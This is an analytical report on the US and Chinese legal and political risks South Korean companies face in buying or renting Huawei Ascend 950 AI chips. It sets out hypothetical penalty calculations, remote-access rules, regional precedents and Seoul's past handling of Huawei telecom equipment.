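The hypothetical order below is for a SuperPod with 1,024 Ascend 950DT chips at $16,000 each. That rough price comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), which estimates the cost of a reported purchase of 160,000 chips by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek at $2.56 billion. Huawei may charge more in Korea than it charges such a large Chinese customer. The distributor's 10 per cent mark-up, the loan for 70 per cent of the price, the service fee of 5 per cent a year and the customer's bill are also assumptions.

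| Transaction | Assumed value | Civil maximum for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor buys the chips from Huawei | $16.4 million | $32.8 million |
| Distributor sells them to the data-centre owner | $18.0 million | $36.0 million |
| Bank finances the owner's purchase | $12.6 million | $25.2 million |
| Contractor services the system for a year | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Software company rents capacity | $0.1 million | $374,474 |

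The owner would face the same maximum penalty for buying the chips as the distributor would for selling them, $36.0 million. BIS could also treat the distributor's purchase and sale as separate violations, with a combined maximum of about $68.8 million. The distributor's gross profit on the order would be $1.6 million.

For small orders, the fixed amount sets the maximum. A server with eight chips would cost $128,000 at the assumed price, and twice that is $256,000, which is less than the fixed $374,474. The value of the order determines the maximum from 12 chips upwards. The table leaves out networking, storage and cooling, which a buyer would normally pay for in the same contract.

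The software company's penalty depends on how BIS values the transaction. BIS's penalty guidelines start from the invoice, but if there is no clear price, BIS may consider the market value of the goods or the benefit the company gained. A renter billed $100,000 would argue that the transaction was worth that amount.

BIS often settles for much less than the maximum penalty. In April 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives in breach of the foreign direct product rule. The maximum, twice the transaction value, would have been over $2.2 billion, so Seagate paid less than 14 per cent of it. The same percentage of the Korean owner's $36.0 million maximum would be about $5 million, which would hurt a mid-sized company but which it could survive.

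### Why losing American chips could cost more

A cloud operator could lose much more than that from a sanction that cut off its American supplies. Another hypothetical company, which rents out 10,000 Nvidia chips at $2 an hour each and has customers for them 70 per cent of the time, would earn about $123 million a year from them. The full $36.0 million fine would equal only about three and a half months of that revenue.

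If the operator were placed on the Entity List, it could keep running the 10,000 chips, but it would struggle to get spare parts and software updates and could not buy the next generation while its competitors did. A denial order could stop the business sooner because it also restricts use and servicing. Chinese and Korean accelerators could replace some of the lost capacity, but customers whose programs are built on CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, would probably move to another cloud first.

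Operators with American chips also face a remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million, or roughly 2,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, and the rule also covers later changes of use. A Korean operator that buys chips for domestic customers could therefore come under the rule a year later by signing a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

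BIS wrote the November rule to control American chips, but its terms may also cover the Ascend 950. If the Ascend 950 is subject to the EAR, as BIS presumes, it falls into the same control category as those chips. One SuperPod with 1,024 chips has a total TPP of about 8.2 million, which is under the rule's limit, but two have about 16.4 million, which is over it. A Korean operator that rented two SuperPods to Chinese customers might therefore have a problem under the November rule as well as under GP10. BIS has threatened foreign companies involved in evading the rule with Entity List placement and temporary export bans.

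American suppliers may act before BIS does. Lichtenbaum advises companies to find out whether their customers use Chinese chips of this class, and to ask those customers to confirm that they comply with the EAR. According to Crowell's summary of BIS's due-diligence guidance, the agency already expects suppliers of advanced chips to obtain written assurances from data centres, and it recommends visits or independent audits. BIS wants extra scrutiny of sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. An operator with Ascend and Nvidia machines in the same building would have difficulty hiding the Ascend machines from its Nvidia supplier. If the supplier then delayed a shipment out of caution, the operator could not appeal to BIS, because BIS would not have imposed a penalty.

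### Renting an Ascend chip in another country

A Korean company might hope to avoid these problems by renting computing time on Ascend hardware abroad. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after the Chinese launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Customers rent time on a 1,024-card system of the kind Huawei wants to sell in Korea, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Peter Zhou, the head of Huawei Cloud, presented the launch as global in September, according to Huawei Cloud's *Press Releases*.

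It remains unclear whether Korean customers can sign up, because the launch reports refer to overseas customers in general and do not mention Korea. Huawei lists cloud regions in Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong, Indonesia and the Philippines, and a local cloud in Malaysia built with partners. It lists none in Korea, so a Korean customer would almost certainly use chips in another country.

Huawei has not specified which of these places have Ascend 950 chips. In July, it presented a cluster service in Thailand based on UnifiedBus, its chip-linking technology, but the announcement did not identify the chip (AAP, *Huawei Cloud Launches Agentic Infrastructure and CodeArts Agent OBT in Thailand*). The November licence requirement for advanced chips going to most of these places gives Huawei a reason to keep the machines in China and have data sent there.

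Huawei and several Chinese partners have already built a cluster on that principle. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, describes a data centre with 950DT chips in the southern Chinese city of Shantou. The centre cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), stands beside a landing station for undersea cables and began operating in November. Foreign customers send their data to Shantou and receive the model's results. The user is then the only party on the Korean side of the transaction, with no bank, distributor or maintenance contractor involved there.

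American lawyers have mostly discussed remote access as a way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips abroad. BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access and impose penalties. The November rule instead controls the supply of chips to a data centre based on whom the data centre will serve.

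That position on exports only partly helps a Korean renter. If cloud service is not an export, no one has exported a chip to Korea, but GP10 also forbids use. A company that rents an entire cluster for a month to train its own model uses those chips in the everyday sense of the word, because it chooses the programs they run and nobody else can use them during that time.

The renter could reply that the cloud company uses the chips and sells the renter the output. The EAR's definition of "use" lists operation, installation, maintenance and repair, which the cloud company handles. But BIS wrote that definition mainly for technology controls, and it may not apply to GP10. The House bill also gives the renter some support, because Congress would have less reason to legislate if BIS could already regulate every remote user. But the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, wanted to close a gap in the export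 rules, and that gap does not narrow GP10's ban on use.

The less control a renter has over the hardware, the stronger its argument. A company that pays to query a Chinese model over the internet may not know which chips produce the answers. If DeepSeek installs the 160,000 Ascend chips it has reportedly ordered, many of its foreign customers could be relying on them without being told. Such customers would usually lack the knowledge that GP10 requires. A company that orders Huawei's "Ascend 950" service by name could hardly make the same defence.

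The bill could remove much of the doubt. According to Freshfields, it defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction elsewhere, with at least a negligent level of knowledge. It does not specify which countries or items BIS should control. A Korean company remotely using an Ascend chip in Shantou would fit the definition if BIS is right that the chip is subject to US law. As of mid-November, the bill had passed only the House, so BIS did not yet have the power to control remote access.

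### The enforcement record

BIS cited no penalty for using an Ascend chip when it issued the guidance. Neither Crowell's alert of the same month nor Lichtenbaum's article of August 2025 mentions one. Crowell did expect more enforcement, particularly against non-American companies whose products fall under the foreign direct product rule.

BIS modelled the guidance on its 2022 aircraft lists, which quickly led to action. It published the first list in March and issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot and two other Russian airlines in early April. Those cases were easier because Boeing aircraft are plainly American and anyone with a flight tracker could see where they had landed. To bring a case over an Ascend server, BIS would first have to learn that the server existed, and would then need evidence of how a Chinese factory made the chip.

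Even a long period without a public case would be weak evidence that BIS considers the use of Ascend chips acceptable. Few of these chips have reached countries outside China, so BIS has had little to pursue. It can also send a private warning instead of starting a public case, and it generally has five years to bring a civil one. Seagate's settlement came about 19 months after its last shipment to Huawei, and the guidance was less than 19 months old in early December 2026. Korean companies would learn more from a contested case than from a settlement, because BIS would have to defend its presumption about how the chips were made, and the companies could see what evidence is enough to rebut it.

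### The risk from China

A Korean company that follows the American guidance risks legal action in China. Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations. Huawei could use the law to sue the company in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop. China's Ministry of Commerce cited the law when it objected to the guidance in May 2025.

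The government can also act without a lawsuit. It can freeze assets in China, refuse visas and forbid Chinese companies to do business with a sanctioned party. The Unreliable Entity List lets the ministry restrict a foreign company's trade and investment if it cuts off a Chinese company for non-commercial reasons. China's 2021 blocking rules allow the ministry to prohibit compliance with a particular foreign law. These rules bind Chinese companies, including Korean groups' subsidiaries incorporated in China.

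China has already used the sanctions law against a Korean group, though not over chips. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of assisting a US government investigation into Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. The sanctions barred companies and individuals in China from dealing with them. China suspended the measures for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with Washington. The case suggests that Beijing may respond to cooperation with an American authority even when the company is Korean and the cooperation takes place outside China.

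Companies that sell or manufacture in China have the most to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory plants there filled with American equipment, so both the American and Chinese governments can hurt them. A Korean cloud operator with no Chinese customers or assets has much less to fear from Beijing, so the American risk is clearly larger.

The legal risk in China also depends on what a company does and what reason it gives. Chinese law does not oblige a Korean company to buy from Huawei, and a buyer that chooses Nvidia for its software or performance has not carried out an American measure. A letter cancelling a Huawei order "because of BIS guidance" would be much stronger evidence for a Chinese lawsuit. So would a clause requiring every supplier to certify that it has no Ascend chips, although this is close to the precaution that Lichtenbaum recommends. The distributors have the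 fewest options because they have reportedly signed contracts with Huawei and would have to explain why they were withdrawing.

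## What Washington has said and done about Huawei chips abroad

Huawei Korea announced on 26 December 2025 that it planned to sell Ascend chips in South Korea, and 정 published the details on 1 July 2026. Neither seems to have prompted a public statement from any US official, whether in the Commerce Department, the State Department, the US embassy in Seoul or Congress. There is also no sign that American negotiators raised the plan in trade talks with Seoul, though they may have done so, or warned a distributor, in private.

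The closest thing to a US response came from Congress. On 5 March 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, and Ro Khanna, its senior Democrat, wrote to four US agencies asking them to put Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, under the same restrictions as its parent. Financial News' *U.S. expands sweeping controls to Huawei subsidiaries* (2026) treated the letter as bad news for Huawei Korea, because potential customers were already reluctant to buy from a company under growing American pressure. But as the newspaper describes it, the letter was about Futurewei, not Ascend chips or the Korean market.

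In October 2026 the US barred two electronic devices from its market because they contained Huawei chips. This was the first use of a new measure that covers a product's key components as well as finished Chinese goods, according to 이데일리's *美, 화웨이 칩 탑재 기기 판매 차단…中 반도체 규제 첫 적용* (2026). The measure could apply to goods that a Korean manufacturer exports to the US with Huawei chips inside, but not to Ascend servers running in a Korean data centre.

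US diplomats have opposed Huawei and other Chinese suppliers more openly outside South Korea. *Chinese embassy rebukes US pressure over Dominican telecom project* (Feng, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the US ambassador to the Dominican Republic urged its government to make the Vietnamese operator Viettel use only technology from "trustworthy" countries. *China firmly opposes US moves blocking normal cooperation* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in August China's embassy in Argentina accused the US of revoking visas to obstruct local companies' work with Huawei. Both accounts come from a Chinese state newspaper. The Dominican dispute concerned telecoms, and neither account mentions AI chips. Still, they make it unlikely that US diplomats in Seoul are silent simply out of habit.

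A more likely explanation is that American officials had no one to address, because no Korean customer for the Ascend 950 had been named when Huawei announced its plan. In both Latin American cases, companies were already working with Huawei or building a network. BIS had also already stated its position in its May 2025 guidance, which covers the 950 without naming it. Washington's silence does not suggest that it has accepted the sale.

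### What the legal warning costs Washington

BIS does not need a treaty, Seoul's consent or inspectors in Korea for the guidance to work, because it relies on companies' own lawyers to stop a purchase.

The guidance has mainly hurt US relations with China. BIS issued it just after talks in Geneva at which the US cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent and China cut its own to 10 per cent. Within a week, Beijing accused Washington of undermining the talks, The Japan Times reported. A public warning aimed at Korean buyers could restart that quarrel, which may be another reason Washington has held back. In November 2026, the administration issued its rule on remote access to chips as President Trump was travelling to China to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

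### American systems as the alternative

Washington also tries to offer other countries an American alternative to Huawei. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI technology from US adversaries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy and public finance, such as export loans and guarantees.

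The packages resemble Huawei's own integrated offer, except that several American suppliers can contribute to each package, and public finance could help the packages compete on price. The order places no duties on Korea and does not require foreign customers to give up Chinese equipment, although an American lender could make that a condition of a loan.

BIS (2026) repeated the broader aim in its press release on the November remote-access rule, saying the US was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The rule makes that adoption harder in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries for which it added licence requirements, although Morrison Foerster note an exception for certain customers headquartered in the US. Huawei Cloud already operates in four of these five countries. A Korean company can still buy Nvidia chips for ordinary domestic use without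 a licence.

### What Korea has agreed to

South Korea signed its own technology agreement with the US, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 29 October 2025. The two governments said they intended to promote exports of American and Korean AI, from hardware to applications, and to bring their AI policies closer together. They also plan to strengthen enforcement of rules that protect sensitive technology, and to cooperate on research security, quantum computing and other fields. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it creates no legal obligations.

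Nothing in the deal restricts the purchase of Chinese accelerators. The passage on protecting technology comes closest, and American officials could cite it to seek Seoul's help in investigating an Ascend sale. But such protections usually cover technology leaving a country, and a Korean buyer would be importing it.

The trade and security fact sheet that Trump and the Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, issued on 14 November 2025 sets out tariffs and Korean investment in the US, and includes a promise to act together against other countries' unfair trade practices. It does not restrict Korean companies' choice of AI chips.

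On 12 December 2025, two weeks before Huawei Korea's press conference, South Korea joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want more secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. The members signed a declaration pledging to reduce excessive dependence on individual suppliers and to build "trusted" technology systems. A Huawei SuperPod in a Korean data centre would fit badly with those aims. However, the declaration is not binding and lists no forbidden suppliers, so a Korean company could not breach it by buying a SuperPod.

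Korea also belongs to a binding supply chain agreement under the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a US-led economic grouping. The agreement requires members to share information and coordinate when supplies run short, but not to exclude Chinese products.

None of these texts forbids Korean companies from buying an Ascend system. American influence over Korea comes more from the permissions and investments that Korean chipmakers need. Samsung and SK Hynix depend on US approval to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and Financial News expects tighter controls to make upgrades there harder. The Korean government therefore has reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over Huawei, even without a written promise.

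Washington needs Korean companies too, as Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, citing resistance to a potential $45 billion investment by SK Hynix in New York. American AI accelerators rely on Korean high-bandwidth memory, so any punishment that disrupted SK Hynix's production would also hurt Nvidia. This limits how severely Washington could punish the largest Korean groups, but gives little protection to a mid-sized cloud company or distributor.

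### Malaysia in May 2025

Malaysia is the closest test of what happens when an Ascend deployment becomes public. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS issued its guidance, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching spoke at the launch of a national AI infrastructure programme. Teo said Huawei's Ascend chips would power the system, which would run local versions of models such as DeepSeek (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*). It would have been the chips' first deployment outside China. Press reports at the time gave a target of 3,000 Ascend units by 2026.

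David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shared reports of the speech on Tuesday. Teo's office soon retracted the remarks about Huawei, and the Malaysian trade ministry called the project a private initiative. By Wednesday, Huawei had told Fortune that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

The speed of the retreat suggests that pressure worked, although no explicit American threat to Malaysia became public. In the post, Sacks used the episode to argue for selling more American chips and repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited Malaysia's access to them. But Malaysia was negotiating over American tariffs and wanted Nvidia chips for its growing data-centre industry, so its government could see the risk without being told.

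There may also have been no firm deal to cancel. Huawei's denial is as consistent with a minister announcing a project too early as with a project collapsing under pressure. The case is therefore better evidence that governments do not want to be seen sponsoring Ascend systems than that American pressure can stop a signed purchase. It did not end Huawei's interest in Malaysia, since press coverage of the Korean plan in December also mentioned a launch there.

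Malaysia later made a more specific commitment in its October 2025 trade agreement with the US, promising to align with American export controls and ensure that its companies did not undermine them. Washington could use such a clause to demand action against an Ascend importer. None of the texts Korea signed in the same months contains an equivalent clause.

The Korean plan may also be less exposed to American pressure than the Malaysian one. A minister had presented the Malaysian project as national policy, so the government could quickly disown it. Huawei Korea wants to sell to companies through private distributors, and customers need not announce their purchases. Washington would probably begin to apply similar pressure only if a Korean ministry financed an Ascend system or a well-known company acknowledged buying one.

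### The United Arab Emirates and conditional supply

Access to American chips gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, a direct reason to drop Huawei. G42 had used Chinese equipment for years, but its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security commitments that the US and UAE governments supported. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

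American officials had a stronger form of pressure over G42 than in the Malaysian case, because G42 needed American licences and they could tie each approval to its conduct. An ordinary sale of American chips to a Korean company needs no licence. BIS could add Korea to the countries where such sales need one, but this would punish Nvidia's Korean customers, including those that have never considered Huawei, and damage the alliance with a country that supplies much of the memory for American accelerators. Unless it does, the US has to rely on the threat of penalties after a company buys Huawei chips, or on Nvidia and other suppliers setting their own conditions.

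### The argument over blocking Huawei

Supporters of strict controls want to limit both the American chips that reach China and the chips China exports. When BIS issued the November rule, Moolenaar said that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The case for stopping Huawei's exports is that foreign sales would help fund its next chip, increase the number of programmers who write for CANN, and make customers depend on a Chinese company for repairs and updates. If Huawei's chips result from export violations, as BIS presumes, unrestricted foreign sales would also reward those violations.

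Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that restrictions on American sales help Chinese competitors. In May 2025, when Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge from new limits on the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, he called the controls a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has made the same argument about third countries. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* describes the company's fear that Chinese AI platforms would fill the gap if Washington restricted American sales there.

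Nvidia has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on that interest. AI developers tend to stay with the chips their programs already run on. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia chips, they have to adapt their models to Ascend, and Huawei can then offer foreign customers software that many developers have already tested.

These arguments do not directly contradict each other. A government could let Nvidia sell chips to almost everyone and still try to keep Huawei out of foreign markets. The Trump administration moved towards that combination in May 2025, when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and warned against Ascend chips. The dispute is over whether Huawei would have grown more slowly if its Chinese customers had been free to buy American chips.

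Evidence on that point is mixed. The Korea Daily's *NVIDIA AI Chip* (2026) concludes that the controls are holding back Chinese AI for now but speeding up Huawei's long-term self-reliance. Lim cites a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which considered a US lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even with very aggressive controls. If so, the controls cost American companies sales and delay China only briefly. But Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the US limited AI chip exports in 2022, so unrestricted Nvidia sales would probably not have stopped it.

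Nvidia's argument applies only indirectly in Korea. Korean companies can buy Nvidia chips, so American rules have not created a gap for Huawei to fill there. Huawei's opening comes from price and from the wish for a second supplier. Controls on sales to China can still affect what Huawei offers Korean buyers. They give Huawei more customers at home, which brings in money and improves its software for later exports, but those customers also compete with Korean buyers for a limited supply of Ascend chips. A Korean company is more likely to face a shortage if it orders in 2026, and more likely to benefit from the improvements if it orders in 2029.

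### Nvidia's sales to China in late 2026

The US has alternately tightened and loosened its limits on Nvidia's sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia model. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the US, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check who will use them, including remotely. The chips pass through the US so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff.

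By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had applied to sell. But in July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

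Shipments then rose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved for both companies. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these products to China.

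Nvidia stopped its sales to Chinese customers even though it had approvals. Three days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the sale of older chips needed no further limits. The administration had therefore not blocked the sales, and Nvidia could presumably resume them if Chinese customers still wanted the chips.

Washington is willing to consider licensing sales of the American H200 to Chinese companies while it warns Korean companies against using the Ascend 950, even though the H200's total processing performance, about 15,800, is roughly twice the Ascend's. These positions are legally compatible, because a licence makes the H200 sale lawful and BIS objects to the Ascend on the ground that it was probably produced without one. But Korean executives may reasonably doubt that the danger of powerful chips is Washington's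 only concern, since the same policy also protects American companies' share of foreign markets.

Officials within the administration disagree as well. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved action three times while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, held it up. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Predicting how strictly the US will apply the Huawei guidance therefore means considering more than the views of the agency that issued it.

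### Bills that could affect a Korean buyer

Congress is considering several bills on chips and China, but none of the main ones would directly forbid a Korean company to buy an Ascend system. Financial News describes three that gained support in November 2026, after Huang's resignation, since reversed, had strengthened critics of Nvidia's sales to China:

| Bill | Main change | Likely effect on a Korean buyer |
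|---|---|---|
| OVERWATCH Act | Congress could review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China | Little direct effect; Chinese demand for Ascend could rise |
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips would need security features such as location tracking and remote disabling | American chips could become less attractive |
| MATCH Act | The US would press allies, including Korea, to match its controls on chipmaking equipment and technology for China | Huawei could have fewer chips to export |

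The Chip Security Act could unintentionally make American chips less attractive to some Korean buyers. A data-centre owner who worries about depending on a foreign supplier may not want a chip that reports its location or that someone else can switch off. Huawei could cite such features as a reason to buy its chips instead, although its customers would also depend on a foreign company for updates and spare parts.

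The MATCH Act would put more pressure on the Korean government than on Korean buyers. Seoul would have to decide whether to restrict sales by Korean equipment makers, many of which have customers in China. If it and other allies complied, Chinese factories would find it harder to expand, and Huawei would have fewer chips to divide between customers at home and abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act matters more than the other three bills to a company that rents Ascend computing time from abroad. The House has passed it, but supporters will have to start again if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Backers of the other three bills want to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. If that fails, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, expects the new Congress under Democratic leadership to take up the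 Chip Security Act early.

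## How Seoul has handled Huawei, from phone networks to AI chips

The South Korean government has faced American objections to Huawei twice before, when the mobile operator LG Uplus bought Huawei equipment for its 4G (LTE) network in 2013 and its 5G network in 2018. The government left both decisions to LG Uplus but kept sensitive government and military communications off the equipment. It has announced no comparable policy for Ascend chips, so the phone networks are the best guide to what it might do.

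### The LTE contract of 2013

When South Korea's three mobile operators began building LTE networks, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung led the equipment market. Huawei offered lower prices, and LG Uplus, the smallest operator, was the first to accept, because it wanted to reduce its total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus lifetime running costs). LG Uplus kept its other suppliers, so Huawei never built the whole network. ETNews recalled in July 2026 that LG Uplus bought from Huawei despite security concerns, and people in the chip industry expect Huawei to sell AI accelerators in much the same way.

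The American objections soon became public. On 27 November 2013 Robert Menendez and Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations and intelligence committees, asked the Obama administration to assess the "potential threats and security concerns", in a letter obtained by The Daily Beast (2013). About 28,000 American soldiers were stationed in South Korea, and the senators argued that the alliance could not operate effectively without secure telecoms networks.

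Seoul at first declined to intervene. Lee Dong-ho, the science ministry official in charge of network regulation, told Reuters that buying from any foreign supplier, not just Huawei, raised a security concern. Lee said Huawei was following local regulations, the authorities could monitor for breaches and the ministry had no plan to look into the deal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US concerned over South Korean telecom*. The US then raised the matter directly with the Korean government. Mobile World Live, citing the Korea JoongAng Daily, quoted an unnamed source who acknowledged the American complaint but described the contract as basically a matter of trade and business.

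### Keeping military traffic off Huawei equipment

By February 2014 the United States and South Korea had reached a compromise. US officials told The Wall Street Journal that South Korea had agreed to route sensitive American and Korean communications over separate networks (article reposted by Strategic Study India, 2014). Huawei equipment would not carry sensitive Korean government traffic, and it would not be used at US bases in Korea or connected to them, according to passages quoted in Media Matters' *Obama Administration Already Fixed The Cybersecurity Threat* (2014).

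American officials described the outcome differently. Hours after the Journal's report, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, quoted an official who said Seoul had not taken the concerns seriously. Both accounts could be accurate, because Seoul had protected the most sensitive traffic but LG Uplus could still use Huawei equipment for its ordinary customers.

LG Uplus said only that its clients included US military personnel and that it would try to keep them satisfied, according to PhoneArena's *South Korea to route US communications over non-Huawei gear*. Its statement did not address the security concern. SK Telecom and KT, the two larger operators, also had some Huawei equipment but said that it did not handle sensitive traffic.

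Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, warned that American and Korean military and government personnel would "inevitably use this network", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Military Voices Worries Over South Korean Use of Chinese Telecom Gear*. The compromise protects a base's official communications by routing them separately, but a soldier who phones home on a private LG Uplus contract still uses the commercial network.

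Members of Congress raised the subject again in December 2016, fearing that the Korean government itself might award Huawei a contract. Three of them asked the defence secretary, Ash Carter, to examine the risk to American troops, Mobile World Live reported.

### The 5G network

In 2018 SK Telecom and KT chose Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia for 5G, while LG Uplus again included Huawei. LG Uplus had a technical reason to do so, because it had bought cheap LTE equipment from Huawei in 2013. The first 5G networks were "non-standalone", meaning a phone used the LTE network to set up and control its connection and the 5G base station added speed. The LTE and 5G base stations had to coordinate closely, which is easiest when the same company makes both, so choosing another supplier would have been more expensive for LG Uplus.

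American pressure was stronger this time. In June 2019 the US ambassador in Seoul, Harry Harris, publicly urged Korean companies to choose trusted suppliers. CSIS's 2020 analysis, *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma*, said that President Moon Jae-in did not welcome the attention and noted that Republicans and Democrats agreed on Huawei. A change of president in Washington was therefore unlikely to solve Moon's problem.

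Seoul gave much the same reply as in 2014. In June 2019 the presidential office said that LG Uplus's Huawei equipment was separate from military and security communications. In 2020 the US State Department listed SK Telecom and KT, but not LG Uplus, as "clean" operators, and asked South Korea to join its campaign against Chinese suppliers. That October the foreign ministry answered that private operators decide whose equipment they use.

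The South Korean government therefore banned nothing in either dispute, and LG Uplus got the savings and bore the risk. It had to defend the purchase to its customers and American officials, and would probably have had to pay to replace the equipment if it had given in. The US government, by contrast, helps small American operators pay to remove their Huawei equipment.

### What Huawei still supplies

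Winston Jiang, a senior Huawei Korea executive, told a forum of Korean chief information officers on 24 November 2026 that Huawei remains a major supplier of 5G base stations in the Seoul area. According to *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파* (방, 2026), he also said that LG and Samsung were substantial users of Huawei storage and that the internet company Kakao was a large user of its power products. Huawei Korea's other customers include banks, schools and hospitals. Jiang was promoting the company and gave no contract values, but the list suggests that many large Korean organisations are willing to buy Huawei hardware when they see no particular legal or security problem.

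Huawei's Korean business is still small and depends heavily on LG Uplus. According to Financial News, LG Uplus paid Huawei Korea an estimated 86.1 billion won in 2024, 41 per cent of the subsidiary's revenue, and was probably the only customer above 10 per cent. The payment was down 15 per cent from the year before. Financial News' *Warning signs for Huawei’s growth engine* (2026) reports that total revenue rose from 208.4 billion won in 2024 to 233 billion in 2025, but operating profit stayed at about 6.3 billion. The newspaper attributes Huawei's difficulty in winning large customers to security worries and foreign sanctions.

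AI systems are attractive to Huawei Korea because, at roughly $16,000 per chip, a single SuperPod with 1,024 chips would bring in about 22 billion won, nearly a tenth of the subsidiary's 2025 revenue.

Some Korean politicians want the government to restrict the existing equipment. At a National Assembly audit in October 2025, Kim Jang-gyeom of the conservative People Power Party, then in opposition, urged the second vice-minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, to prepare measures against Chinese telecoms equipment and consider phasing out Huawei's. In September 2026 Choi Hyung-du, from the same party, called for a complete survey of Chinese core telecoms equipment in the main public networks and in public and financial infrastructure (송, 2026, *최형두 의원 "美 통신망 화웨이 장비 25% 잔존…국내 中 장비 전수조사해야*). The government had probably not published an inventory by then, since Choi was asking for a survey.

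There is no sign that the government adopted either proposal. A separate requirement could still reduce LG Uplus's dependence on Huawei. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the Assembly on 23 October 2026 that operators must introduce standalone 5G, which does not need LTE, by the end of the year as a condition of keeping their radio frequencies. An operator with a standalone network has less reason to buy its LTE and 5G base stations from the same company. However, the government imposed the condition to improve 5G service, and LG Uplus can meet it with Huawei equipment.

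The European Commission proposed a law in January 2026 that would in effect require EU members to exclude Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE from their telecoms networks. South Korea has not proposed anything similar.

### No stated policy on Ascend chips

Huawei Korea announced its plan in December 2025, but the presidential office and the science, industry and foreign ministries do not appear to have said publicly whether Korean companies should buy Ascend chips. They also do not seem to have accepted or rejected the American claim that using the chips may violate US law. The National Intelligence Service, which oversees the security of government computer systems, has published no known warning about them.

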